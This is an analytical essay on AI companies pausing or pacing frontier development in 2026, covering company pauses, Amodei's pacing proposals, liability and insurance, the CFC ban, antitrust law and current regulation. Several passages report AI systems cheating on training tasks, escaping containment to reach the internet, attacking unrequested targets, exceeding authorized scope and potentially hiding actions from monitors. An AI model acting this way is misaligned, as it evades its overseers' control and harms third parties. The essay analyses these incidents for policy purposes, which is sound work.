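The same post described earlier stops that Anthropic had made without a public incident forcing it to. In February, it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

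The engineers are in one way better evidence of restraint than the summer pauses, because Anthropic was under no pressure from a scandal when it put off features it could have sold. But a thief who copied a model would take the company's most valuable property, and a model that cheats is a worse product. Much of the harm Anthropic was trying to prevent would have fallen on Anthropic, so a company that cared only about money might have made the same choices.

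The post distinguished two kinds of pacing. Within a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means an arrangement that keeps companies from undercutting one another on safety, which requires governments to take part and outsiders to be able to check compliance. Anthropic claimed to be doing the first and asked for the second as soon as possible.

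### Amodei's essay and its reception

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive argued for industry-wide pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because a large group of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

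He proposed three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said the second step would need government support because some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

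Amodei wrote that if companies slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was not asking them to halt training. A joint slowdown is the common rule from the example of two companies and one prize.

A rule of this kind would favor whichever companies were ahead when it took effect. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier at the time. He noted that some people read the essay as marketing before Anthropic's public offering, but he took it at face value. Both suspicions are reasonable. But companies that would profit from a limit on everyone are also more likely to support one, so self-interest doesn't make the proposal bad.

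Other executives mostly agreed with Amodei. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Alberto reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the essay. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping capabilities from the public would not have prevented the incidents that worried Amodei, which happened while companies were testing their models.

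Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed. He implied on September 15 that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. He was in effect defending voluntary restraint. Meta's delay is another case of a profitable company holding something back, but it is weak evidence of what Meta would do if waiting meant losing a market to a competitor.

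President Trump refused to slow development. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Associated Press reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. In China, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Each government made the competition argument about the other country, much as McGinnis had expected. The companies' support for a common rule was of limited use because the governments that would have to make it were unwilling.

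### OpenAI stops again

On September 20, eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and said, as quoted by the Press Trust of India, that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, but OpenAI's own account and the dates suggest that the September incident prompted it.

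This pause covered more than the one in August. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of the closed environments where it trains and tests models. Some found previously unknown software flaws, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, cut its training systems off from the internet and resumed training on October 1. The pause was useful as well as symbolic, because without it OpenAI might have kept training its most capable models in an environment they could escape.

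No one outside OpenAI decided whether the repairs were good enough. Earlier in the year, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

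Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's pause and ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. The release does not contradict his essay, which did not ask companies to stop releasing models, but it does show that a company that stops alone can expect its competitors to keep releasing them. Altman had quickly matched Amodei's promise to admit evaluators, which requires a company to give up much less than stopping its most advanced training does.

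OpenAI also held back a product. On September 28, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed on November 18 that the company was holding the model back. By then OpenAI required a safety review and a safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough to proceed) before a model could move from research to employee use, or from employee use to customers. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases.

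This was probably OpenAI's most expensive stop, because paying customers had to wait at least several weeks longer for a new model. But many businesses would not want a model that goes beyond its instructions, and an accident caused by such a model at a customer's office could have cost OpenAI more than the delay did.

### Anthropic's delay and Google's releases

At the end of November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the delay as one of several steps the company had taken on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic was prepared to extend it. The company wanted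 time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developers intend.

Small-scale research continued in the meantime. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

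Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It adds that the company had listed the delay as a risk to investors a month earlier, in its filing for the public offering. The secrecy about the dates is a real weakness, although METR's staff inside the company may be able to check them. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible, as Tech Trenches partly concedes, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal trouble.

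Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had claimed a larger sacrifice in October, when he wrote in a post quoted by Tech Trenches that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. That delay was much longer than any of the pauses in training, but the estimate of how much of the lead Anthropic lost is his own.

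Anthropic continued to sell its existing products, and it released new versions of two models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about the essay, reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If so, Google was releasing new models quickly while OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic prepared to train its next model later than planned. Google's models may have been safe to release. But Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and his company evidently did not think that partial stops by two of them met that condition.

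| Stop | Trigger | Work stopped | Work continued | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks | No total; perhaps $4–15 million of computing for the investigation |
| OpenAI's largest run | The break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | One very large reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Until August 28 | No figure |
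| Anthropic's summer pauses | Unauthorized access during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training and customer products | Several weeks, longer for some environments | No figure |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorized internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Released products, apparently | 11 days | No figure |
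| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Public release | Sales of earlier models | From late September, and still in force on November 18 | No figure |
| Anthropic's next model | No incident, by the company's account | Start of pretraining | Small-scale research and product sales | At least six weeks | No figure |

### Why the companies stopped

The stops show that a profitable company can pause. This does not refute the profit objection, whose fourth premise is only that the gain will draw in at least one capable developer. That could be true even if most companies were careful.

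Pauses this short may also have cost the companies very little. In Gan's model of three labs, finishing a month later lowers a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent if its rivals do not slow down. At that rate, an 11-day delay would lower it by about 1 percent and a six-week delay by just under 4 percent. The real figures could be quite different, partly because the companies kept much of their other work going. If the 1 percent figure is right, a company that cared only about its own earnings would still gain from an 11-day pause if it lowered its chance of ruin by more than about one percentage point. OpenAI could easily have believed that a pause would do this, since its agents were breaking into other people's systems.

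The companies may have stopped because they feared what their models would do, worried about lawsuits, wanted to keep their customers' trust, or hoped to look dependable before selling shares to the public. Several of these reasons probably applied at once, and there may have been others.

OpenAI had reason to worry about lawsuits, because it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity involving its agents. A company worried only about being sued would mainly want to keep its models away from other people's computers. OpenAI did cut off its models' internet access before it resumed training. But it also began to require stronger evidence that models behave well throughout training, even when they are contained, which is easier to explain if the company was worried about the models themselves. Fear of lawsuits also doesn't explain Anthropic's winter delay well, if no incident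 came before it.

The desire for customers' trust is a good explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but a poor one for Anthropic's summer pauses, because customers didn't know about the pauses. They might have become useful publicity later, but if that had been the purpose, Anthropic could have announced them right away.

If share offerings explain the restraint, it should fade once the shares are sold. Anthropic's delay outlasted its offering, which counts slightly against this explanation. But its staff and early investors still have an interest in the share price, because most of them cannot sell the bulk of their shares until about mid-May 2027. The price rose about 7 percent on the morning Amodei's second essay appeared. As Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

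Some evidence could distinguish between these explanations. Records of the meetings where the companies decided to stop would show whether people talked mostly about danger, lawyers or investors. Computing logs would show whether the chips were used during a pause for safety work or for other research on making models more capable. Evaluators with access to both could report on them. Outsiders can also watch what a company does when its interests conflict. If Anthropic put off its training run again in the second half of 2027, with no recent incident, no pending share sale and Google ahead of it, concern about safety would be by far the most plausible reason.

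Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a similarly mixed assessment of Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is left with no choice by circumstances. That seems a fair description of OpenAI as well.

Whatever the motive, most of the stops came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic later admitted, in an assessment of its own incidents, that its checks before release had not shown that its models could misbehave so seriously. Companies that wait for an incident can learn from it when the damage is small, as it was in 2026, but they may not get that chance with a self-replicating technology.

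### Pausing and relinquishing

Joy wanted some technologies left undeveloped, whereas the companies paused to find out how to continue. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest example. The company found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Joy would have opposed building such a machine because of this ability, but OpenAI set out to build better safeguards and then release it.

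The stops are closer to an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and public pressure encourages it. In the second, developers agree to pause together under certain conditions. In the third, they agree to pause if any of their models fails tests run by a shared auditor. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The 2026 stops mostly resembled the voluntary version, but they were not coordinated, because each company set its own threshold and judged for itself when it had met it.

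In his second essay, Amodei rejected relinquishment of the whole field, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from it, and thought companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Joy had made a similar promise about his own software in 2000. Neither man said what would convince him, so it is hard to hold either of them to his promise.

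Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages its rivals to improve their safety practices but also to race toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the race because even the best current practices are far from adequate. If he is right, a few weeks' delay along the way does little to reduce the danger, although it could still give researchers time to find a particular flaw, as OpenAI's pause in September did.

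One of Amodei's proposals comes closer to what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment. It concerns full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as writing that this would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He wants the law to prevent it by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait, which an agency could extend, would give people time to study the new model first.

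Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the wait on itself. Research on safety and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which research qualifies. A developer can also do everything it had planned once the 14 days are over, so the wait delays the use of a dangerous technique but doesn't require the developer to give it up. Giving it up would cost Anthropic far more than a delay if, as Mowshowitz thinks, its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI.

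## Making restraint pay: liability, insurance and common rules

If companies continue dangerous work because it is profitable, governments could try to make it less profitable. By 2004, Joy wanted compulsory insurance against catastrophe. In his TED talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) defended the idea by arguing that trying to "regulate away problems" probably wouldn't work, whereas markets were "a very strong force."

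Joy's example was a new drug. Instead of getting a regulator's approval, its maker would have to convince an actuary, who calculates risks for an insurer, that the drug was safe. In *How much do we need to know?*, an interview for New Scientist (Huang, 2006), Joy expected dangerous products to become expensive, so that "the most expensive would be withdrawn." He proposed insurance as a substitute for the government regulation he had reluctantly turned to in 2000.

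Suppose a factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage to its neighbors. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to cover it. A safer design cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the premium to $1 million, but costs $5 million a year more to run. An owner who cares only about money would choose the dangerous design without insurance, but with insurance the safer design saves that owner $4 million a year.

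This kind of insurance is meant for business ventures that go wrong. It does nothing about terrorists, who won't buy a policy, and Joy's talk was largely about small groups who might start a pandemic on purpose. To guard against them, he still wanted to limit access to dangerous information.

### A fine for going fast

In the earlier example of two companies competing for a prize of 100, each gained 24.5 by going fast, whether its rival went slowly or fast. A penalty above 24.5 would therefore make going slowly the better choice in both cases. With a penalty of 25, a company facing a slow rival can expect 47 from going fast and 47.5 from going slowly. Facing a fast rival, it can expect 7.5 from going fast and 8 from going slowly. Both companies therefore go slowly and neither pays the penalty. Each can expect 47.5, compared with 32.5 when both went fast without a penalty.

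But a company will discount a penalty that it may escape. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that go fast, the fine has to exceed 49. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 245, more than twice the whole prize. A prize of 1,000 would raise the necessary fine tenfold, so a fine fixed in dollars deters less as the industry gets richer.

The European Union ties its largest fines to a company's size. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $68 billion. For a company with that much turnover in a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

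That is much smaller than $24.5 billion, the penalty needed if the prize is worth $100 billion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the prize is everything a company hopes to earn by winning, perhaps over decades, whereas turnover is one year's sales before costs. The Commission can also demand that a company withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost it far more than the fine. The ceiling is weakest against a new company with great prospects and almost no sales, which would face a fine of at most €15 million. Under the Act, companies are fined for breaking duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, not for developing models too quickly.

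### When the damage is more than a company owns

Liability makes a company pay after the harm instead of before it. Suppose the law does not penalize speed itself, but requires any company that was going fast when a catastrophe happened to pay damages. Against a slow rival, a fast company faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so the damages would have to exceed 122.5 to outweigh the 24.5 it gains by going fast. But the catastrophe would also destroy the prize, leaving the company only its other business to pay from. If that business is worth 50, the threat of damages lowers the company's expected payoff by only 10. It can still expect 62 from going fast, against 47.5 from going slowly.

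The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Japanese law, for example, makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for accidents without limit, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company could not pay for the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, and the government took control of it the following year. By 2016 the government estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, about $190 billion.

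Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way around the problem for AI. Courts would charge companies extra for small accidents that could have been much worse, while the companies still had the money to pay. If an AI system did $10 million of damage, and a court found that one in 1,000 such accidents would become a $100 billion disaster, the court would add $100 million to the damages, which is the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of case he has in mind, since the damage seems to have been small compared with what a more capable group of agents might do.

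The idea would give companies a reason to care about near misses, but someone would have to estimate odds like the 1 in 1,000. Experts' estimates of such odds differ by factors of ten or more, and a jury would have little evidence for choosing among them. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, so a legislature might have to authorize larger awards.

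### What an insurer can price

When a company must carry insurance, the insurer's money is also at risk, so the insurer has its own reason to inspect the company. This works well for cars, because insurers can use data from millions of accidents to estimate what each kind of driver will cost them. Joy's drug example also suits insurance fairly well, because harm to one patient in 1,000 will become apparent once enough people have taken the drug.

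Insurers have much less evidence for pricing an event that has never happened. Suppose six companies have trained frontier models for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 30 company-years. The true risk might be 1 in 10,000 per company per year. But even if it were 9 percent, there would be about a 6 percent chance of getting through all 30 company-years safely. The fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover would be $1 million at the lower risk and $900 million at the higher one, and an insurer could not tell from the clean record which is right.

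Insurers also depend on accidents happening separately. They can pay for one burned house out of the premiums on thousands of others, but a flaw in a widely used AI model might hurt thousands of customers on the same day. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

An insurer might also sell the cover too cheaply. The blog post *Bill Joy* (2008), a reply to the TED talk, points out that nothing would stop insurance companies from taking a chance and running up debts they could never repay. It appeared two months after the American government rescued the insurer AIG, which had done roughly that with mortgage investments. An insurer that underprices cover for a rare disaster wins customers from careful competitors and earns good profits until the disaster comes. Regulators would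 have to check that insurers could pay, so insurance could not replace regulation as fully as Joy hoped. Premiums would not reflect the harm of a disaster that left nobody to make a claim.

Nuclear power shows what insurance can do with government help. In 1957 American insurers would cover a reactor accident only up to $60 million. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total. Today the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. They can be charged more than $150 million for each reactor, or about $16 billion altogether. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants. Since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry has run its own inspections, and an insurer formed by the plant owners uses the results when setting premiums.

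Frontier AI developers could form a pool like the nuclear industry's, which would give each of them a financial reason to complain when a rival took risks. But the nuclear pool would not come close to covering an accident as expensive as Fukushima, and the cap on liability leaves victims or the public to pay the rest.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

The best-known case of an industry giving up a profitable product worldwide came about through a ban rather than liability. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory and helped organize opposition to regulation. But in newspaper advertisements in 1975, it also promised to stop production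 if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses grew. DuPont looked for substitutes until about 1980, then cut back because they would cost more and further rules had become less likely. A company that switched alone would have lost customers to producers of ordinary CFCs.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by half by the end of the century. But on March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. On March 15 a panel of scientists organized by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere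 too, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

Historians disagree about why DuPont supported the treaty. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article, "There's money in the air", that DuPont expected to gain from regulation. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity made by many companies, but few could make the substitutes that a ban would force customers to buy. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history of the ozone treaties, doubted the popular story that DuPont had a substitute ready and supported the treaty to sell it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave much of the credit to science and diplomacy.

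The dates suggest that DuPont's two decisions had different main causes. The company changed its position in 1986, before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so fear of American rules that would not bind foreign competitors explains the change better than new evidence does. The reversal in March 1988 is hard to explain without the panel's report, because neither the law nor the substitutes changed in those three weeks. The prospect of selling substitutes probably made both decisions easier. DuPont kept its 1975 promise only after a treaty had committed its rivals to large cuts.

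Governments changed the prices too. Limits on production made CFCs scarce, which would have given producers a windfall, so Congress imposed a tax on CFCs in 1989. It started at $1.37 a pound, more than the main CFCs had cost a few years earlier. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

An AI company would find a similar ban much harder to accept. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell something else to the same customers. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating would also do more harm under a ban on a self-replicating technology than it did under the ozone treaty. Scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery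 only slightly.

### Asking for rules

DuPont would not stop alone but supported limits that also bound its competitors. OpenAI took a similar position on September 9, 2026, when it called for binding national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked for common testing, independent assessment, stronger security and reports of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that the company wanted evaluations that a model must pass before release.

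A company can consistently ask for a common rule while refusing to slow down alone, since a common rule can leave every company better off. But most of what Lehane asked Congress for would not limit the speed of development. He wrote that governments should agree on when development should slow or stop, but he didn't say when that should be.

The statement was a change of direction for OpenAI. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) had warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. In June 2026 it published a plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. By September it was endorsing four California bills, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it had previously lobbied against some of them. Lehane said the recent jump in capabilities had made OpenAI reconsider.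 The rogue agents of that summer had also made new rules more likely, which gave OpenAI good reason to help write them.

### Lobbying and large companies

Other parts of the industry have spent heavily to prevent rules. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposed state regulation and attacked Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Industry lobbying therefore doesn't always work against restraint.

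The opposition has weakened both state and federal measures. New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments cutting these to $1 million and $3 million. In Washington, PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft order would have given the government 90 days to review the most capable models before release. Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry, including from his former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks. The order he signed in June called for only about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) confirms.

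Companies may also support a rule because it hurts their smaller competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03 percent of sales for a company with $68 billion in sales, but 20 percent for one with $100 million. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility of this motive when OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy in August about a federal framework that officials had discussed with the largest companies but had not published.

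Lehane answered that federal rules should cover only the handful of companies building the most capable systems and should not restrict open models in general. This would spare startups most of the cost, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would become subject to the rules just as it got close. That disadvantage may be worth accepting if the rules reduce the danger, but it gives the leaders a reason to want the rules even if they don't reduce it.

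### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

The companies could try to make a common rule themselves, but American competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or cut output without asking whether they did any good, and judge most others by weighing the harm against the benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

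Antitrust officials have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce smog, and the carmakers settled by promising not to. Such agreements are also hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

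A slowdown that prevents catastrophes differs from a cartel in where the gain comes from. In the two-company example, the companies' combined payoff rises from 65 to 95 because the prize is more likely to survive, not because customers pay higher prices. But customers wait longer for better products, and a judge would have trouble telling how much of a real agreement's benefit came from safety.

In September 2026, within about a week of Amodei's call to pace the frontier, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI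 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm the companies' paying customers. Public agreement that slowing down would be good is weak evidence of a deal to do it, especially since Anthropic released a new model that same month. But the suit may make company lawyers more nervous about any meeting to discuss a slowdown.

According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted would have let companies discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies resisted because they feared it would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration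 And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies need no exemption because the law already permits genuine work on safety. He is probably right about sharing information on attacks and flaws, which the government approved for cybersecurity in 2014. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A federal law on joint research offers only partial protection. In December 2024, the government also withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and the commentary *The "Safety" Cartel* notes that it was slow to replace them. As late as November 17, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of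 Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* was asking lawyers whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes both new legislation and clearer guidance from regulators. Legislation would solve more of the problem, because companies would not need an agreement with one another if Congress ordered them all to slow down. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would benefit them, so a company that wants everyone to slow down has another reason to ask Congress rather than its rivals.

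### Rival governments

Even a well-designed fine may not work on a government, because no foreign regulator can force it to pay. Changing what is profitable therefore does not answer McGinnis's military objection to Joy. CFCs did not pose this problem, because no country expected a military advantage from refrigerants.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments and companies use the rivalry between the United States and China to justify removing safety rules that would be worth keeping even if a country cared only about its own security. The argument for removing them assumes that a country can keep the lead it gains, but he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Rules that prevent accidents and theft would also protect the country that adopts them.

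That is a good argument for rules that barely slow development, such as better security. It is less persuasive for a long pause, since a lead of a few months could still matter to a government that expected rapid progress. Abiri thinks the idea survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Profit may explain why a company warns lawmakers about China, but it doesn't explain why the lawmakers were already worried.

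### What the current rules require

None of the main rules now in place in the United States and Europe tells an AI company how fast it may go.

| Instrument | Limit on speed | Outside audits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | None | Yes, by promise | None |
| California's SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | Standards for assessors and auditors | Up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 |
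| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | None | The Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

In the White House accord, companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord named no common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves." Gan points out that writing the four promises into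 law would make them binding but would still leave each company free to choose how fast to proceed.

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it. This gives a company's own promises some legal force. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, so it could remove a promise to pause, as Anthropic did from its own policy in February 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of OpenAI's statement, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. These laws cover who may assess AI systems and what standards auditors must meet, which should make a later audit requirement easier to enforce.

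In July, Lehane (2026) counted Illinois among the states moving toward a common baseline with California and New York in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, and the other two states' laws. A shared baseline would spare companies the patchwork of state rules OpenAI had complained about and make it harder for a developer to gain by moving to another state.

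The American fines are too small to change a decision worth billions of dollars. A company with revenue of $68 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fines may still work for duties that cost little to meet, such as reporting an incident, because a company saves very little by staying silent and risks embarrassment if someone finds out. To slow development, a law would need something like the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed, with a penalty that grows with what a company could gain by skipping the wait.

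AB 1864, another of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed, is a much narrower common rule and addresses a danger closer to Joy's original fear. It would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that produce it, follow federal screening standards. Many suppliers already check orders for dangerous sequences voluntarily, but this costs them money and can send customers to a competitor that doesn't check. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove that competitor's advantage while changing very little for suppliers that already do it.
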